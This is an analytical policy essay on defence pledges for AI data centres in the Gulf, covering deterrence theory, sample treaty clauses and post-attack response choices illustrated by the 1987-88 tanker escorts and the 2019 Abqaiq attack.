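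Comparing countries with and without pledges can't show that a pledge diverted any of Iran's attacks. Nearly half the missiles and drones Iran fired before the April ceasefire went to the UAE, which had no written pledge, while Bahrain and Qatar, which had pledges, received fewer. But the UAE also offered more targets, and it joined strikes on Iran's weapons at some point. The UAE also received help without a pledge when Israel sent it an Iron Dome air-defence system and troops to operate it, according to Axios' *Israel sent "Iron Dome" system and troops to UAE during Iran war* (2026).

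A calculation suggests why the pledges could do little once the war had begun. A threat deters an attacker if *p* × *C* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the attacker's estimate of the probability that the protecting state responds, *C* is the damage a response would do to the attacker, and *G* is what the attacker gains from the strike. Suppose *G* is 10 and *C* is 50. The threat works if the attacker thinks a response is more than 20 percent likely. If the protecting state is already bombing the attacker, however, a further response might add only 5 to the damage. The attacker would gain more than it lost even if it were certain of a response.

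Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if the other side can avoid punishment by holding back. In March 2026 Iran could not stop the American bombing by sparing Qatar. A pledge is therefore most likely to work in peacetime or during a ceasefire, when the protecting state still has punishment to withhold.

The Saudi-Turkish-Pakistani pact was signed in similar circumstances, after Saudi Arabia's ceasefire with the Houthis had already collapsed. La Nouvelle Tribune, citing the news site Middle East Eye, reports that Riyadh invoked the pact against the Houthis. Pakistan and Turkey have sent Saudi Arabia troops and air-defence crews, so the pact may have brought help even though it didn't prevent the October attacks on Riyadh's airport. *The Saudi-Turkish-Pakistani Mecca Agreement*, from the Polish research institute PISM, describes the pact as formalising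 existing military cooperation. If so, some of that help might have come anyway.

### Whether an attacker believes the promise

A government can sign a pledge without intending to fight, so an attacker looks for signs that the government has spent resources on the promise or would suffer for breaking it. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes these two kinds of signal. A leader can sink costs, for example by paying to deploy troops, and cannot recover that money whatever happens later. A leader can also tie their own hands by making a public commitment that would be politically embarrassing to abandon.

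Fearon analysed both signals in a mathematical model of a crisis. Leaders did better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, because they bear a sunk cost every time but face embarrassment only if somebody challenges the promise and they back down. But tied hands also made war more likely after a challenge, since backing down had become more damaging. In the model, leaders never bluff with either signal. Fearon acknowledged that real governments often send half-hearted signals, so the model is better at explaining why costs matter than at predicting how any particular government will behave.

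By this reasoning, the Qatar order ties American hands only loosely. Trump signed it alone, Congress did not vote on it, and a successor could ignore it without breaking a promise of their own. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which takes political effort in advance and gives many senators a stake in keeping the promise. An air-defence battery at a campus is a sunk cost that can also defend the site against missiles.

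Researchers disagree about how much leaders fear embarrassment. In survey experiments, Michael Tomz (2007) found that Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) found that in real crises leaders usually avoided unambiguous threats, and the public cared more about the policy than about consistency. So voters who think a data center is not worth a war may forgive a president who breaks a promise to defend it.

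Attackers can also look at whether states have kept past promises. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) examined alliance commitments in wars from 1816 to 2003 and found that states honoured about half of them, and only 22 percent after 1945. These figures probably understate how reliable alliances are, because attackers tend to choose victims whose allies look unlikely to help, and the data exclude pledges that prevented wars.

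The closest precedent for a strike on a data centre is the 2019 attack on the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais, which interrupted nearly half of the kingdom's oil production. The Houthis claimed the attack and Washington blamed Iran, but the United States did not retaliate with air strikes. Freer (2026), in *In America First era, Persian Gulf States are beefing up security*, dates the Gulf states' doubts about American protection to at least that year. The United States had no written duty to defend those plants, but an attacker judging a new pledge would notice that the attack caused expensive damage and killed nobody, as would probably be true of most strikes on data centres.

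#### Small forces as hostages

Stationing soldiers at a site is often proposed as a way to resolve such doubts. Schelling argued that the American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but that the soldiers' deaths would have made it almost impossible for the United States to stay out. Recent studies have cast doubt on this theory, which is the basis for tripwire forces.

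Dan Reiter and Paul Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, argue from historical cases that small deployments do not reliably deter. A small force cannot stop an attacker from quickly taking what it wants, and its losses do not necessarily oblige a president to fight for what is already lost. They recommend deploying forces large enough to change the local balance of power. But their argument mainly concerns the seizure of territory. An attacker can wreck a data centre without occupying it, and a single Patriot battery can change the outcome of a small missile attack. Their argument supports sending the battery to intercept missiles, but not to deter an attack by putting its crew at risk.

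*The Tripwire Effect* (Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward, 2023) tested the theory's assumption that soldiers' deaths create strong public demand for war. Americans were given hypothetical scenarios of attacks on foreign countries, which varied in whether American soldiers died. The study found little evidence that the deaths had this effect. People may react more calmly to hypothetical deaths than to real ones, and a president might retaliate without public pressure. Still, the finding gives a host country reason to doubt that a handful of foreign guards would guarantee intervention.

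### Being drawn into a war

A believable pledge exposes the protecting state to the risk of entrapment. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) showed why no wording removes the problem. A firm commitment reassures an ally that its protector won't abandon it, but may encourage it to be more confrontational. A vague commitment restrains the ally but leaves it afraid of abandonment and perhaps inclined to look for another protector. Snyder based his argument on the European alliances before 1914 and on NATO.

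In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Michael Beckley (2015) examined American military disputes from 1948 to 2010 and found only five in which alliances plausibly drew the United States in: the Vietnam War, two crises over Taiwan, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He thought other motives mattered more even in those cases. American governments had protected themselves by writing loopholes into their pacts and by refusing to support allies' adventures.

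Beckley's evidence suggests that entrapment is rare, but a single case can do great harm. More than 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam, so one case in sixty years could outweigh all the crises that allies helped to prevent. His explanation for why entrapment is rare also depends on loopholes in alliance commitments, and an unconditional promise to defend a campus would remove that protection.

#### Protected parties that take more risk

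Brett Benson's *Unpacking Alliances* (2011) covers 1816 to 2000 and distinguishes promises to defend an ally against attack from promises that could also support the ally's own aggression. The wider promises were associated with more conflict. This correlation doesn't show how much of the conflict the wording caused, because a state planning a war will look for an ally willing to support it.

Moral hazard can also help deter attacks. In a later model by Benson, Adam Meirowitz and Kristopher Ramsay (2014), a protected state that fears war less may resist threats more firmly, and an attacker who expects this may stay away. Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds (2011), using data from 1816 to 2001, found that states with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to start an attack. The evidence supports attaching conditions to a pledge, such as a rule that it lapses if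 the host attacks first, rather than refusing all pledges for fear of emboldening the host.

None of these studies covers companies. An operator protected by a military pledge may skip blast walls or spare transformers it would otherwise have bought, but the protecting state can make them a condition of the pledge.

#### Hosts drawn in by their protector

In 2026 entrapment mostly meant the United States drawing Gulf states into a war with Iran. Several Gulf leaders had warned Washington in January against escalating, according to TRT World's *Gulf allies, under Iran strikes, feel the heat*. The United States and Israel attacked anyway, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf. Trump called this his "biggest surprise" of the war, according to Middle East Eye's *'Asset or liability?'*. *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears* (Al Lawati and Anderson, 2026) reports that when Gulf leaders met him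 in New York in September, they feared both deeper involvement in the war and weaker American protection.

The Atlantic Council published a proposal for formal treaties, joint command and "consultation before the shooting rather than briefings after". It also noted that smaller allies have often used formal alliances to pull larger ones into conflicts, so Washington would accept some risk of entrapment in return for a say in its partners' defence. A host can ask for a narrower version, in which the protecting state must consult the host before any attack likely to bring retaliation on its territory. Presidents would resist this, because warning several governments makes surprise harder. Even a few hours' notice would give the operator time to evacuate staff and start copying data.

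### Two sample clauses

The main drafting choice is whether to name data centres or cover them under a wider category, as the clauses below show. Both clauses require the host to declare that it has been attacked and to ask for help, because the right of collective self-defence depends on those steps.

**Named-site clause**

> 1. This clause covers the AI data centres listed in the Annex and the substations, cooling plants and cable links listed for each.
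> 2. A cyber operation counts as an armed attack if it causes damage comparable to that of a physical strike.
> 3. If the Host State declares an armed attack on a listed site and requests help, the Parties shall consult within 24 hours. The Protecting State shall help defend the site and may use force against the attacker.
> 4. The Protecting State owes no help if the Host State began the hostilities, or if the Operator has not met the protection standards in the Annex.

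**General clause**

> (1) The Protecting State shall treat an armed attack on the Host State's territory or critical infrastructure as a danger to its own security. (2) If the Host State declares that such an attack has occurred and requests help, the Parties shall consult at once. The Protecting State shall then take the lawful measures it considers appropriate, including armed force if necessary. (3) The Protecting State owes no help if the Host State began the hostilities.

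An adversary that wants to do harm without bringing a response would look for actions just below each threshold.

| Adversary's action | Under the named-site clause | Under the general clause |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs an unlisted data centre next door | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Bombs a power station 50 km away that feeds the campus | Not covered unless listed | Covered |
| Lands one drone beside the building and cuts its power | Covered, if the host calls it an armed attack | The protecting state can call it too minor |
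| Locks the cooling controllers with malware for two days | Arguable, because no equipment breaks | Arguable, with no rule on cyberattacks |
| Has an allied militia fire the drones | Covered, but perhaps only against the militia | The same |
| Threatens banks and contractors until they withdraw | Not covered | Not covered |

A clause that names the protected sites also shows an adversary which sites it can hit more safely. If the protecting state listed five of the Gulf's 124 or so data centres, about 119 would be outside the promise. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defensive perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded five months later. Historians doubt that the speech caused the invasion, but American officials have since been wary of publishing where their commitments end.

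A general clause covers the sites that a list would leave out, but an adversary may not believe it for every small target. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker holds back only if it sees at least a 20 percent chance of a response. A general clause that raises the perceived chance to 25 percent everywhere protects every site, but one that raises it only to 18 percent protects none. A named-site clause might raise the chance to 40 percent for the listed sites and lower it to 5 percent for the others, which would protect only the listed sites. The named-site clause would therefore be the better choice only if the protecting state could not convince attackers that it would fight for the whole country.

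Repeated small attacks are a problem under both clauses. An adversary could keep a campus offline for months by sending one drone a week, with no single attack serious enough to justify a war. Drafters can narrow this gap by letting the host count several attacks within, say, 90 days as one. The protecting state and the host would then need to keep a shared record of incidents, including those the host would prefer not to publicise.

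Neither clause covers economic coercion, such as the Iranian parliament speaker's October threat against AI companies' backers. If a bank is threatened, loan guarantees or state-backed insurance would probably help more than a promise of force.

### How much to say in public

Clear wording makes an adversary less likely to misjudge the protecting state and is easier for the host to show investors. But it also shows the adversary where it can act freely, and it makes the protecting state look weak if it doesn't follow through. Ambiguous wording leaves the protecting state more choice and may make both the adversary and the host more careful. The best-known example is American policy on Taiwan. Since 1979, US law has treated an attack on the island as a matter of "grave concern" without promising to fight. C-SIPA uses the same phrase about aggression against Bahrain.

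Ambiguity works only if the adversary thinks force is a real possibility. After Abqaiq, the fighting of 2026 and Barrack's speech in Doha, Iran could reasonably read vague American wording as reluctance to use force. Decades of arms sales and a large fleet in the region also support American policy on Taiwan, whereas a new promise to protect a data centre would have no record of its own.

The pledge can be exact about the trigger, the 24-hour deadline for consultation and the defensive help the protecting state will send, because none of these commits that state to bombing anyone. It can leave open what the protecting state will do to the attacker. This gives the host something definite to rely on and still lets the protecting state choose a retaliation that fits the attack.

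*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division in its proposal for an American strategy to deter attacks on AI. A workshop of 14 experts rated the proposal among the ten most important priorities. Some contributors work for companies that sell AI security services, though those companies have less to gain from a deterrence strategy than from the paper's recommendations on audits and testing.

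The strategy would have two parts. A short, deliberately unspecific public statement would warn that stealing or sabotaging American AI systems has consequences. A detailed, largely classified document would help officials choose a response. It would link categories of hostile action, such as theft of a trained model, sabotage of infrastructure or coercion of staff, to levels of response, without setting an automatic penalty for each. Gekker and colleagues mention sanctions and diplomatic measures as examples of responses.

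Proponents of a declared response strategy give two main reasons for adopting one before a crisis. Adversaries may currently expect little punishment for attacking private AI companies, because the US government has never stated how it would respond. If the government then improvises a response after an attack, it faces the consequences of escalation without having had a chance to deter the attack. Proponents also want officials to decide in advance how to act when an attacker denies responsibility, since American agencies can often identify who carried out a cyberattack but find it harder to publish convincing proof. No government office is responsible for producing such a strategy, so it remains a proposal.

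Gekker and colleagues also warn that declaring AI assets strategic could show adversaries how valuable and vulnerable those assets are. This concern carries less weight in the Gulf, where Iran has already published target lists and filmed Stargate UAE. It matters more for a site that no adversary has yet singled out, which is a reason to name that site in the classified plan rather than in a public annex.

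The proposal concerns American assets, and the Abu Dhabi campus doesn't fit that category neatly because it has Emirati leadership and American partners. The classified plan would have to state whether sabotage there counts as an attack on American AI, and whether that changes if G42 becomes a US company.

The host also needs to know part of the plan. Emirati officers need to know what help to prepare for, and the Americans need the host's request before they act. The Qatar order's instruction on joint contingency planning offers a way to share this part without publishing it. It can name the officials on both sides who may make and receive the request at any hour, the forces that could arrive within a day, and the evidence each side will collect. The protecting state can withhold its list of possible targets for retaliation.

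## Responding to an attack without widening the war

Even with a carefully worded pledge, a government makes its hardest choices after an attack, within days and on incomplete evidence. If it does too little, the attacker may try again, but if it does too much, it can start a war over a damaged building. The United States faced this problem in the Gulf when it escorted tankers in 1987 and 1988, and again after the 2019 attack on Saudi oil plants.

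### Six decisions after an attack

The decisions come in roughly this order, although new evidence can send officials back to an earlier one.

| Decision | How it goes wrong | How that shows |
|---|---|---|
| Establish what happened | Leaders speak before engineers have inspected the site | The official account changes within days |
| Attribute the attack | Officials assume that whoever made the weapon also launched it | Allies condemn the attack but won't name the attacker |
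| Consult the host state | The protecting state assumes the host wants retaliation | The host plays down the attack or refuses the use of its bases |
| Choose a response | Commanders pick the easiest targets, whatever the attacker values | Attacks resume within weeks |
| Signal limits | The message reaches the enemy's leaders but not their units | Enemy ships or launchers keep moving after the protecting state has stopped |
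| Decide when to stop | Officials add new aims once the fighting has begun | The target list grows after the first targets are gone |

Attribution means establishing who launched the weapons, who supplied them and who gave the order. Radar tracks and satellite images can often show where a drone came from, and debris can show who made it. Proof of who gave the order usually has to come from intercepted messages or informants, which intelligence agencies are reluctant to reveal.

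The responses need very different forces. Sanctions, a joint public accusation and help with repairs need no troops. A cyber operation depends on access gained beforehand. Extra air defence leaves the launchers intact, but an air strike can destroy them or a drone workshop. A strike needs aircraft or cruise missiles, precise intelligence on the targets, and more air defence for every host country the enemy can reach. Those defences should arrive before the strike, because retaliation may follow within hours.

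### An attack on a substation

Suppose an American company has built a 300 MW campus in a small Gulf state. One night, six drones cross the border from a neighbouring country, where a militia armed by a larger hostile state holds territory. The host's guns shoot down four. The other two set fire to the substation that feeds the campus, and the servers shut down. Nobody is hurt. The United States, as the protecting state, has promised to consult the host and take whatever measures it considers appropriate.

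By evening, two armed groups have claimed the attack and the hostile state has denied any part in it. The host's energy ministry has blamed an electrical fire, because the host expects to be the next target if anyone retaliates. Before repair crews clear the site, American officials have to persuade the host to keep the debris and radar recordings, even if it says nothing in public.

On the third day, investigators trace the drones' engines to the hostile state's factories. This is weak evidence that the state ordered the attack, because the militia gets most of its drones from that state. Suppose the investigators had started with a 50 percent estimate that the state gave the order. They would expect to find its engines 95 percent of the time if it did, and 80 percent of the time if the militia acted alone, so the discovery raises their estimate only to 54 percent. An intercepted message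 that was eight times as likely to exist if the state gave the order than if the militia acted alone would raise it to about 90 percent.

On the fifth day, satellite images of launch rails show which militia fired the drones. The host agrees to declare that it has suffered an armed attack and to ask for air defence, but it won't let American aircraft fly strikes from its bases.

#### Defending the site and exposing the attacker

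In one response, the United States sends two counter-drone teams and lends the operator a spare transformer. It publishes the radar tracks, names the militia responsible and imposes sanctions on the militia's parts suppliers. It tells the hostile state, through a third government, that it will strike the militia's launch sites if another attack kills anyone, or if there are two more attacks of any kind within 90 days.

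The militia has lost little, so it will probably try again. If the new defences stop the drones, Washington need take no further action. If a drone gets through, the campus goes offline again, and Washington has to decide whether to act on its warning about a further attack. This response is failing if the attacks become more frequent without killing anyone, if other groups copy them, or if the host starts negotiating with the hostile state on its own.

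#### Striking the launch site

In the other response, carrier aircraft destroy the launch rails and a drone workshop on the sixth night. The strike kills nine militia fighters and two officers from the hostile state, whose presence American planners had missed. The militia can't reach the United States, so it fires its remaining drones at the host's airport. The hostile state buries its officers in public and must choose between retaliating openly and sending the militia better missiles. The host, angry about a strike it never agreed to, closes its airspace to American aircraft. Washington now has to send Patriot batteries to defend the host.

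A rough calculation shows when a strike is worthwhile. Suppose another outage would cost $500 million and a regional war $50 billion, close to the IISS estimate of damage to Gulf energy infrastructure in 2026. A strike that cuts the chance of another outage from 60 to 30 percent saves $150 million on average, so it is worth the risk only if it raises the chance of war by less than 0.3 percentage points. A strike that prevents ten otherwise certain outages saves $5 billion and could justify an increase of up to 10 points.

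On these invented figures, restraint is the better choice after a first attack that kills nobody. That result depends on the assumption that a strike makes war more likely. Some analysts believe the opposite, that failing to strike does, and past Gulf crises provide evidence on this question.

### The tanker escorts of 1987 and 1988

During the Iran-Iraq war, Kuwait asked other governments to protect its tankers from Iranian attacks. The Soviet Union agreed first, and Washington did not want to leave the task to Moscow. American law prevented the navy from defending ships under foreign flags, so the government put 11 Kuwaiti ships under the American flag (Cox 2018, *No Higher Honor*). Cox, then head of the US Navy's history office, writes that the plan assumed Iran "wouldn't dare" to attack the reflagged ships.

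The first convoy, two ships escorted by five American warships, set out on July 22, 1987. Two days later, the tanker Bridgeton hit a mine that the Revolutionary Guards had laid the night before. It stayed afloat and sailed on to Kuwait, with its escorts following because its hull could survive a mine better than theirs. The United States had almost no minesweeping equipment in the Gulf, so it postponed further convoys and sent eight minesweeping helicopters and eventually 14 minesweepers.

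Washington did not attack Iran over the Bridgeton. It got much better evidence on September 21, when American helicopters caught the Iranian ship Iran Ajr laying mines. Navy commandos boarded the ship and found ten mines still on deck. Iran said the ship had been taking supplies to its oil platforms, but the minelaying was now much harder to deny. The United States sent the 26 surviving crew members home through the UAE.

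Iran continued to attack. In October, the Guards planned a raid on the Saudi coast with about 60 speedboats, but rough seas stopped it. The Saudis had sent out ships and aircraft after an American warning, found nothing and accused the Americans of raising a false alarm. Later that month, a missile hit the Sea Isle City and wounded 18 people. The US Navy shelled Iranian oil platforms in response, after giving their crews 20 minutes to leave.

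#### Operation Praying Mantis

On April 14, 1988, the American frigate Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine on its way back from the 25th escort. The blast broke the ship's keel and injured several sailors but killed no one. Serial numbers on other mines in the area matched those on mines from the Iran Ajr. The Reagan administration found this evidence strong enough to act on and attacked four days after the explosion, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. The International Court of Justice later called the evidence highly suggestive but not conclusive.

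In the attack, Operation Praying Mantis, the US Navy used nine ships in three groups and aircraft from the carrier Enterprise. It aimed to sink the Iranian frigate Sabalan, which was notorious for firing into the crew quarters of merchant ships, and to hurt Iran enough to stop it from laying mines. The ships gave the crews of two oil platforms a 20-minute warning before opening fire. After receiving orders to de-escalate, the navy cancelled its attack on a third platform.

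Iran's commanders had received no such order. Their speedboats had attacked an American supply ship, a British-owned tanker and an oil rig, none of which was involved in the operation. An Iranian patrol boat fired a missile at an American cruiser and missed. The frigate Sahand then left port and fired at American aircraft. The Americans sank both vessels, killing at least 60 people by Cox's figures. The Sabalan came out last, and a single bomb set it on fire and disabled it.

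American aircraft could have sunk the Iranian frigate *Sabalan*, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the defence secretary, "I think we've shed enough blood today", according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 018*. The secretary agreed, and Iran towed the ship home. The United States gave up the operation's main target, but it had already done Iran a great deal of harm. Two American marines died when their helicopter crashed, perhaps because the crew was tired.

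Washington had also said it would escalate significantly if Iran fired missiles from its own territory. Several American sailors were sure they had seen such missiles that day. A later investigation found that Iran had fired none, and the United States never publicly accused it of doing so. Cox suggests that Washington may have stayed silent because an accusation would have put pressure on it to carry out its threat.

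#### A month of calm, then Iran Air 655

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) reports that Operation Praying Mantis brought only about a month of relative calm. The operation mostly hurt Iran's regular navy. The Revolutionary Guards, who had laid many of the mines, lost much less and stepped up their activity in late May. Iraq also kept attacking Iranian shipping, which gave Iran a reason to resume its own attacks, and the American strikes did nothing to change that.

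The American mission grew in the meantime. President Reagan allowed warships to fire on Iranian vessels caught attacking neutral merchant ships. The navy offered protection to all friendly neutral shipping, according to ADST (2014), an American oral-history association for diplomats. A promise that began with 11 tankers now covered most of the traffic in the Gulf. A pledge to protect a few named data centres could grow in the same way after the first attack on one it does not name.

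On July 3, Iranian speedboats fired about ten rounds ahead of a helicopter from the cruiser Vincennes. The captain pursued them into Iranian waters, against standing orders, and opened fire. While the two sides were fighting, Iran Air 655 took off 27 minutes late from an airport that both airliners and fighters used. The cruiser's crew matched it to a military signal that probably came from a fighter on the ground. When the captain later asked about the aircraft, he used an outdated track number that now belonged to an American jet. His crew told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when the airliner was in fact climbing.

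The crew sent ten radio warnings, none of them on the frequencies that air traffic controllers used. The captain of a nearby frigate had worked out that the aircraft was civilian but didn't tell the Vincennes, because he assumed its better radar would show the same thing. All 290 people on board the airliner died.

The escorts achieved their narrow purpose of protecting the convoys, none of which was damaged after the first. But Iran kept attacking other ships, and the escorts ended only in September 1988, a month after Iran and Iraq stopped fighting. Cox thinks the loss of the airliner contributed significantly to ending that war. Praying Mantis should not be credited with the outcome.

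### The attack on Abqaiq in 2019

Early on September 14, 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais. Saab (2022), in *Trump Didn’t Kill the Carter Doctrine*, counts 25 drones and missiles. The attack cut Saudi output by 5.7 million barrels a day, about 5 percent of world supply, according to The Business Standard's *The real reason Trump won’t attack Iran*.

Attribution of the Abqaiq attack to Iran took nine days to gain wide support. The Houthis claimed responsibility and Washington accused Iran almost at once. On September 18, Saudi officials said the debris was Iranian but did not accuse Iran of launching the weapons. Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran on September 23. Kagan (2019), in *Attribution, Intent, and Response in the Abqaiq Attack*, argues that the Houthis lacked weapons with enough range and that their false claim, probably coordinated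 with Tehran, turned the American debate towards Yemen and Saudi Arabia's conduct there.

The Baker Institute's *The US Response to Attacks on Persian Gulf Oil Infrastructure* quotes President Trump as saying, two days after the attack, that it "wasn't an attack on us". His administration sanctioned Iran's central bank and sent air defences to Saudi Arabia. Unnamed American officials later told reporters that the United States had also carried out a secret cyber operation against Iran's ability to spread propaganda.

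At Saudi Arabia's invitation, the Pentagon first sent only one Patriot battery, four Sentinel radars and about 200 people, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Statement on Deployment of U.S. Forces and Equipment* (2019). It also put two more Patriot batteries and a THAAD battery on standby. On October 11 it announced that it would send these too, along with two fighter squadrons and an air expeditionary wing to support them.

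Press reports gave different troop numbers because they counted different sets of forces. Lamothe (2019), in *U.S. to send 1,800 Additional Troops to Saudi Arabia*, counted only the new deployment. The Pentagon's figure of 3,000 also included forces it had sent or extended over the previous month, according to its statement, reproduced by Crisis Group. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. Sends Additional Capabilities to Saudi Arabia* (2019) put the increase across the region since May at up to 14,000.

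#### Why Washington held back, and whether it should have

Mark Esper, the defence secretary, told Iran not to "mistake our restraint for weakness" and warned that the United States would respond to an attack on another state. The Baker Institute likewise describes the deployments as a choice of deterrence over a direct attack. Axios' *Iran's militarized oil blackmail exposes failure of deterrence* (2019) instead treated the attack as proof that deterrence had already failed. According to the Business Standard's article, another motive for restraint was that a war in the Gulf would do far more damage to oil supplies than the attack had.

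Kagan, of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wanted a military strike. He accepted that Iran might respond by attacking Americans, shipping or more important Gulf targets. But he thought that Iran was already escalating, and he warned that doing nothing would teach it that it could attack American partners as long as it killed no Americans, and would push Saudi Arabia and the UAE away from the United States. He recommended hitting the Revolutionary Guards in Syria, because Iran's leaders valued their position there and couldn't defend it well. He thought that bombing the launch sites would have been too weak to deter them and that threatening the regime itself would not have been credible.

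In October 2019, Saab, then at the Middle East Institute in Washington, argued in *Trump Is Sending More Troops to Saudi Arabia* (Saab, 2019) that American restraint after the Abqaiq attack meant the Carter Doctrine was dead. The doctrine was a 1980 promise by the United States to use force to protect its interests in the Gulf. He also doubted that 1,800 more troops would reassure the Saudis. By 2022 he had concluded that the doctrine had never worked. If his later view is right, the restraint broke no reliable promise, though it showed everyone how weak the promise had been.

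The host had its own reasons for caution. Farouk (2019) argued in *Saudi Arabia Has Room to Maneuver After the Oil Attack* that Riyadh could benefit from "smart restraint" towards Iran. Saudi Arabia later turned to diplomacy and restored relations with Iran in 2023, in a deal that China brokered. That outcome could support both Farouk's case for restraint and Kagan's prediction that Riyadh would drift away from Washington.

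Later events gave both camps some support. No attack on Saudi oil matched Abqaiq in the following six years. But in December 2019 rockets killed an American contractor in Iraq, and Washington blamed Kataib Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed militia. American aircraft bombed the militia two days later, killing about 25 people, and its supporters then attacked the American embassy in Baghdad. On January 3, 2020, the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran Iran's network of allied militias. The United States had not openly struck back for Abqaiq, the largest attack on property, but the contractor's death started a sequence that nearly ended in war.

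### Property, deaths and militias

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) used wargames to test whether losing a machine provokes less retaliation than losing people. Its 28 players, all with military experience, formed seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams were told they had lost an unmanned Predator drone, and the other three were told they had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people on board.

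None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed a military strike. They suggested diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. One player said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into enemy territory to recover the bodies.

Seven games are too few to show how large the effect is, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so endangering people seems to matter as well as killing them. The mining of the Roberts fits this, since it killed nobody but led to Praying Mantis.

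In real events, too, deaths make a strike more likely, but there are important exceptions. Russia ignored Turkey's downing of one of its drones in 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels after Turkey shot down a crewed jet a month later. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million, and Washington responded with a cyberattack. But when an Iraqi aircraft killed 37 sailors on the American frigate Stark in May 1987, the United States accepted Iraq's apology. When North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, Washington sent a large fleet but did not strike. In both cases, American leaders put other interests ahead of retaliation.

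A data centre also differs from a drone in ways that could weaken the restraint. One of Lin-Greenberg's players called the Predator a "mostly disposable asset", a description that doesn't fit a campus worth billions of dollars that supplies a country's banks. Abqaiq is a better comparison, and the restraint held there despite the cost. But Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks on machines to bring stronger responses once the losses become serious. He tested only American players, so the results can't show how Iranian or Saudi officers would react.

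Restraint over property damage can also encourage further attacks. *The Remote Revolution*, a Boston University summary of Lin-Greenberg's later work, describes a moral hazard in which leaders who don't have to risk their own people start confrontations more often, though usually less violent ones. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise notes that armed drones may make force look less risky to the states that use them. An attacker who expects no strike in reply to a burned transformer has reason to burn another, which is why the private warning in the invented case counts repeated attacks as well as deaths.

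#### When a militia launches the attack

When a militia attacks, its sponsor can deny responsibility, which can make a conflict more confusing but can also help contain it. Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) argues that rival powers sometimes keep quiet about each other's covert involvement to avoid a wider war. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. Washington knew but said little, partly because it feared public pressure to fight the Soviet Union.

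A protecting state could use the same approach after a militia attacks a campus. It can name the militia in public and confront the sponsor in private, which gives the sponsor a chance to stop the attacks without admitting anything. The danger is that the sponsor never faces consequences. Kagan thought the argument over who had launched the Abqaiq attack was largely a distraction, since even a Houthi attack would have depended on Iranian help. That is a fair reason to hold Iran politically responsible but a weaker basis for bombing it, because supplying weapons is not an armed attack under the Nicaragua ruling.

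Sponsors also don't fully control the groups they arm. Kagan himself described the Houthis as Iran's partner rather than a simple proxy, and thought Iran could neither compel nor stop them as reliably as it could Hezbollah in Lebanon. Threatening to punish Tehran for every Houthi drone attack would therefore weaken its reason to cooperate, because it would sometimes be punished for attacks it couldn't have prevented.

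### Limits to agree before an attack

Rules of engagement set when, where and at what soldiers may fire, and crews need to practise them. The warships that sailed with the Enterprise in 1988 had begun drilling on them ten months before Praying Mantis, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1989). For crews at a data centre, the rules could allow firing at drones and missiles over the host's territory but forbid pursuing an attacker across the border without a minister's approval. The Vincennes broke a similar rule, so the force also needs a commander outside the fight who can see every unit's position and order units back.

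Hotlines help only if they reach someone who can stop the shooting. For decades after 1980, Switzerland represented American interests in Tehran and carried messages between the two governments, including after Qassem Soleimani's death. But a message to a foreign ministry may take hours to reach a missile crew, and Iran's regular navy and the Revolutionary Guards had separate commands in 1988. If the attacker is a militia, there may be no one to call. Before a crisis, the protecting state and the host can agree on an intermediary, such as Oman or Qatar, and test how long a message takes to reach the other side's commanders.

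Advance notice can reduce deaths. In January 2020, Iran warned the Iraqi government before firing missiles at American troops in Iraq in response to Soleimani's death. The missiles killed nobody, though more than 100 soldiers suffered brain injuries, and Trump chose not to strike back. But hours later, an Iranian air-defence crew expecting an American attack shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. Any government planning a strike should therefore also find a way to get airliners out of the area without revealing its targets.

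Warning of a strike also gives the enemy time to move. A militia can drive a mobile launcher away in the 20 minutes that the US Navy gave the crews of the oil platforms. A warning makes much more sense when the protecting state wants to destroy a fixed site, such as a workshop, than when it wants to destroy weapons or kill the people who use them.

If a government says when its strikes will end, the enemy knows that the violence will stop if it does not fire back. After a strike on the militia in the invented case, Washington could announce that it had hit the two sites that launched the drones and planned no further strikes unless the militia attacked again. Before the strike, officials should also write down privately what would make them stop if the militia did fire back. In 1988 Crowe made that judgement in the middle of the battle, and a less cautious adviser might have let the fighting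 continue.

Defensive deployments need an end point too. The United States withdrew its THAAD and Patriot batteries from a Saudi air base in 2021, while the Houthis were still firing on the kingdom. A protecting state that sends a battery to a campus after an attack can avoid a similar dispute over withdrawal by agreeing with the host on a condition for leaving, such as the host's crews being ready to take over.

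## Facilities that a rival great power sees as a threat

Iran seems to have struck Amazon more to punish and coerce than to stop any particular work, but a rival great power might attack an AI data centre because of what its chips are computing. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares national power in AI with air power, which depends on airfields that an enemy can find and hit.

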